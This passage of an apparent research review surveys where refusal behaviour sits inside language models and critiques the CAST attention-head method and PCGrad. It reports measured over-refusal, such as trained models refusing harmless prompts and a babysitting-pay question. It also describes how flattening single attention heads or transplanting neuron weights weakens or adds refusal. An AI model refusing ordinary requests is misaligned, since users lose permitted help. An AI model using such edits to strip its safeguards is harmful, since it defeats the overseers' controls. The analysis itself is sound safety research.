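Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with preference data for helpfulness, reasoning and extracting information. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were strongly correlated, while the rankings for reasoning had much less in common with either. Copying the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The researchers concluded that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons.

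That is evidence of competition between refusal and helpfulness more than between refusal and reasoning. However, the rankings show which neurons changed during preference training, and a model may reason with neurons that this training barely changes. Yan and colleagues silenced refusal neurons directly and found that performance in mathematics fell.

Changing a single attention head can also weaken refusal. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) flattened one head at a time in Llama-2-7B-Chat, making it attend equally to every earlier token. Flattening most of the 1,024 heads made little difference. Flattening the most important one raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4% to 64%, although that head contains only 0.006% of the model's weights. Flattening three raised it to about 72%, with little loss on five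 short tests similar to those in the weight study.

Shrinking a head's output almost to zero had a weaker effect than flattening it, and the size of the effect depended on how the researchers chose the heads. When they chose the same heads for a whole set of harmful requests, attack success rose by two points or less on average. When they chose heads separately for each request, the average increase was 22 points on one set and 30 on another, compared with 46 and 50 for flattening. A flattened head may therefore weaken refusal by passing misleading information to later layers, as well as by withholding information that refusal needs.

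*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposed a larger unit, a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model. The method first finds where activations for harmful and harmless prompts begin to diverge. To locate the ends of the run, it then scales the weights of nearby layers and counts how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound harmful.

### How stable these sets are

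If a model reserves certain components for safety, researchers should find roughly the same ones whichever harmful prompts they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* by running each method on ten datasets. They divided the number of components found with all ten by the number found with at least one.

The overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 for individual weights, depending on the model and scoring method, and from 0.48 to 0.62 for neurons. After the researchers removed components that also mattered for ordinary instructions, the overlap fell to 0.15–0.37 for weights and 0.14–0.19 for neurons. They also confirmed that harmful and harmless prompts diverge in the middle of the model, but they couldn't identify a unique set of safety layers.

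Li, Su and colleagues concluded that current methods don't find a stable safety region. But the overlap across ten sets can be low even when any two sets share most of their weights. If each dataset yields 100 weights, with 80 common to all ten sets and 20 found in no other set, any two sets share 80% of their weights, but the ten-way overlap is only 80 out of 280 distinct weights, or 0.29. An overlap of 0.15 could come from sets that share 64% of their weights. The results are therefore compatible with a stable core of safety weights, plus others that vary with the prompts.

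The boundaries of the safety-only set do seem to depend on the datasets used. In Llama-3-8B, adding a tenth dataset lowered the overlap between safety-only neurons by 3.3% when it came from the same source as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it came from a different source.

### Parts that training changes and parts that refusal uses

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) moved weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. One pair was R1-7B, a reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, its safety-trained version. They collected 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and R1-7B answered. R1-7B refused 61 of them after receiving RealSafe's neuron-block weights, but only 8 after receiving its attention weights.

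The version with RealSafe's neuron blocks also refused more harmless prompts. It refused 33 of the 100 chosen to reveal over-refusal, while the version with RealSafe's attention weights refused 2. Neuron blocks have about seven times as many weights as attention in this architecture, which may partly explain both differences. At least 31 of the harmful prompts were refused by neither version, so refusing them probably depends on changes in both kinds of weight.

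Moving only the neuron blocks in layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, the most for any group of four layers. Adding more groups raised the total to 64, and adding the last group lowered it to 61. In the other pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, no single group produced more than two refusals out of 30. So the middle layers contribute disproportionately in one model, but most of the refusal training lies outside them. The study tested no reasoning tasks.

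The importance of neuron blocks here is compatible with the effect of flattening one attention head, because moving weights shows what refusal training changed, while flattening a head shows what the finished model uses. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed nearly as safe when they replaced its attention weights with those from before alignment. The important heads must therefore have acquired most of their function in pretraining. Siu and colleagues found that attention supplies most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts along the refusal direction, while some neuron blocks work against that direction. Refusal training may mostly train the neuron blocks to use information that attention already provides.

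### How CAST scores attention heads

CAST tries to predict which heads refusal training can change without harming general ability. It gives each head a conflict score before training:

opposition = (1 − cos(g_s, g_u)) / 2

sensitivity = exp(R_u − R_s)

conflict score = opposition × sensitivity

Here g_s is the head's gradient on 500 harmful prompts and g_u is its gradient on 500 MMLU questions. The opposition is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite. To measure sensitivity, Cai and colleagues removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate changed. R_u and R_s are the head's percentile ranks for these two changes, respectively, scaled from 0 to 1.

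For example, a cosine of −0.2 gives an opposition of 0.6. If the head ranks at 0.9 for MMLU and 0.3 for refusal, its sensitivity is exp(0.6), or 1.82, and its conflict score is 1.09. With the ranks reversed, the score would be 0.33.

The reported averages suggest that the refusal rank, R_s, contributed almost nothing. When the researchers sorted heads by sensitivity alone, the four groups in Llama averaged 2.38, 1.86, 1.45 and 1.13. If R_s were zero for every head, the formula would give 2.41, 1.87, 1.46 and 1.14. If both ranks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest group would average below 1. Perhaps removing a single head so rarely changed a refusal that nearly all heads tied for the lowest rank. A high conflict score would then mean that MMLU depends on the head and that the head's gradients conflict, whatever its role in refusal.

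Strong conflict was also limited to a minority of heads. In Llama, the quarter of heads with the most opposed gradients had an average cosine of about −0.26. In the next quarter, the gradients were close to perpendicular, and in the remaining half they agreed on average.

### Training a quarter of the heads

Cai and colleagues divided the attention heads of three models into four equal groups by conflict score. They trained only the query weights of one group at a time, using 10,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. These weights determine what each head looks for in earlier tokens and make up roughly 5% to 7% of each model. In the table, all figures are percentages, and safety is the average share of harmful prompts that each model handled safely on three tests.

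| Model | Heads trained | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 68.6 | 91.0 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lowest conflict | 68.3 | 83.8 | 60.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random quarter | 67.4 | 71.4 | 61.7 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Highest conflict | 65.7 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 67.8 | 24.2 | 26.8 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.4 | 87.4 | 44.4 | 67.2 |
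| Llama-3.1-8B | Lowest conflict | 55.7 | 77.2 | 43.0 | 92.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random quarter | 52.6 | 75.7 | 39.7 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Highest conflict | 48.5 | 68.8 | 42.9 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 46.3 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 90.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 47.0 | 27.8 | 8.0 | 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Lowest conflict | 47.6 | 18.8 | 7.4 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Random quarter | 43.4 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 66.1 |
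| Mistral-7B | Highest conflict | 27.8 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | All | 38.5 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 73.0 |

In Qwen, training the lowest-conflict heads preserved far more mathematical ability than training the highest-conflict heads and made the model slightly safer. In Llama, training a random quarter of the heads did nearly as well on GSM8K as training the lowest-conflict quarter. In Mistral, the choice of heads made almost no difference to the GSM8K score but changed the MMLU score by 20 points. Training the highest-conflict heads left Mistral's MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

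Cai and colleagues trained every version with LoRA at rank 32, so even the all-heads version, which updates the query weights of all heads, is not ordinary full fine-tuning. Although its update changed only a small part of the model, along a few dozen directions per matrix, it lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 67 points. This contrasts sharply with the result of the rank-1 updates Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied to neuron blocks. The learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ may have contributed to the drop, since LoRA mostly failed to protect chat models at the same rate in experiments by Sun, Zhang and colleagues.

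### The number of heads and the choice of heads

Much of CAST's advantage over the all-heads version comes from training fewer heads. Llama scored 55 points higher on GSM8K when a random quarter of its heads were trained than when all of them were, and choosing the lowest-conflict quarter added only 1.5 points. Training only a quarter of the heads didn't make Llama less safe, but it did make Qwen less safe, so weaker refusal training could explain some of the mathematical ability Qwen kept.

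Cai and colleagues also trained increasing shares of Llama's heads, starting from either end of the ranking.

| Share of heads trained | GSM8K, lowest conflict first | GSM8K, highest conflict first |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77.2 | 68.8 |
| 50% | 68.0 | 70.6 |
| 75% | 61.8 | 73.2 |
| 100% | 20.8 | 20.8 |

The last column doesn't fit the paper's claim that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the loss of general ability. Llama still scored 73.2% when the three highest-conflict quarters of the heads were trained. Adding the quarter with the least conflict lowered the score to 20.8%. The high-conflict heads alone therefore can't explain the collapse, which must depend on how the updates combine or on their total size.

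The ranking is also unstable. The researchers tried sorting Qwen's heads by opposition alone, by sensitivity alone, and by scores calculated from only 100 questions. The table shows Qwen's GSM8K accuracy after training each group.

| Ranking | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict score, 500 MMLU questions | 36.2 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 83.8 |
| Opposition only | 29.5 | 34.5 | 28.5 | 83.7 |
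| Sensitivity only | 28.9 | 23.1 | 55.5 | 29.6 |
| Conflict score, 100 MMLU questions | 86.8 | 58.8 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Conflict score, 100 GSM8K problems | 75.4 | 86.6 | 44.6 | 80.2 |

With the main ranking, the two middle groups did even worse than the highest-conflict group, so the score identified one good group but did not predict the order of the rest. Opposition alone identified an equally good group. This suggests that the score's success in Qwen came mostly from the gradients, even though cosines between gradients are hard to interpret as absolute amounts of conflict. With 100 MMLU questions, the highest-conflict group had the best GSM8K score.

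In Llama, the group with the lowest conflict scores on GSM8K problems had the worst GSM8K accuracy after training, at 63.4%, even though calculating the scores from those problems should have made them better at protecting mathematics. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method underestimates how much some heads matter, because removing one head seldom disrupts a chain of reasoning when others can compensate. That is plausible, but it also means the score can't reliably locate conflict between refusal and written-out reasoning.

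The paper reports correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between a group's average conflict score and the general ability the model lost per point of safety gained. Each correlation uses only four groups, so it would have to reach about 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Multiple-choice and written-out scores

Training all of Qwen's heads lowered its score by less than one point on MMLU and by 67 points on GSM8K. Qwen was instructed to give only the letter of the answer on MMLU but to solve GSM8K problems step by step, so a model that stops writing out its working can keep its MMLU score and still fail at GSM8K.

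The paper gives examples of this. In one problem, a lake has 45 frogs and another has 20% fewer, and the task is to find the total. The model trained on all heads answered 66 with no working, whereas the model trained on the lowest-conflict heads worked out the correct answer, 81. On a problem about an internet bill, the all-heads model gave the right number, again without working. It also refused a question about babysitting pay, so over-refusal caused some of the loss. The paper doesn't report how often either failure occurred.

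A general loss of reasoning ability would also not explain why Qwen with all heads trained scored slightly higher on MATH (26.8%) than on the much easier GSM8K (24.2%).

Qwen's GSM8K scores after training different groups of heads also fall mostly at two extremes. Of the 20 scores in the table of rankings, nine are below 37% and eight are above 75%. Training that either preserves or removes a habit could produce this pattern more easily than gradual damage could. One could test this by starting each answer with a line of correct working, because a model that had lost only the habit should then be able to continue.

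The Llama and Mistral results are harder to interpret. Llama's MMLU score fell by 13 points when all heads were trained, so skipping the working can't explain all of the losses. In Mistral, training the highest-conflict heads nearly destroyed the MMLU score but affected GSM8K no more than training other heads did. Mistral may have stopped answering with valid letters, or lost something it needs for multiple-choice questions. Either way, a drop in MMLU score doesn't reliably indicate worse reasoning.

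### Projection across all heads

The researchers also trained the models with PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of the refusal gradient, using MMLU questions as the general task. When all heads were trained, PCGrad raised Llama's GSM8K score from 20.8% to 71.0% and lowered its safety only from 90.6% to 89.8%. Most of the GSM8K loss was therefore avoidable without choosing which heads to train. Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 24.2% to 88.2%, but its safety fell from 88.7% to 77.0%.

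Combining projection with the lowest-conflict heads gave Llama 82.2% on GSM8K and 89.7% on safety. In Qwen, the same combination gave 84.4% and 80.4%, about the same as using those heads without projection. Choosing a random quarter of Qwen's heads gave much worse results with projection (36.2%) than without it (71.4%). Removing a conflict should not do that much harm, so the results for a quarter of the heads probably vary a lot with the particular heads or the training run.

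### What finding a part can show

A part of the model can be important for refusal and still have other uses. The strongest evidence that a part is used only for refusal is that removing it stops refusals and leaves everything else intact, but the studies of weights and heads tested other abilities mainly with short tests. Those tests could have missed a large loss of reasoning, since Qwen could keep its MMLU score while losing most of its ability to do written mathematics. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly concludes that local components suggest that some refusal behavior is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

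The heads that matter most in a finished model also aren't necessarily the ones that training has to change. Training any one of four non-overlapping groups of heads in Llama raised safety from 67.2% to between 91.3% and 94.8%. No particular quarter of the heads was necessary, which counts against the idea that refusal and reasoning must compete for the same heads. The two could still share representations, because the frozen heads keep running and the updates change what later heads receive.

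None of these groups preserved all of Llama's mathematical ability, and even the best combination of head selection and projection left its GSM8K score five points below the original 87.4%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the neuron blocks, where Zong and colleagues found most of the refusal training. They also computed the conflict map only once, before training, whereas Gao and colleagues regularly update their list of safety-critical neurons because it changes as the weights do. Training selected neuron blocks and updating the selection as the weights change would show whether the remaining five-point loss is also avoidable.
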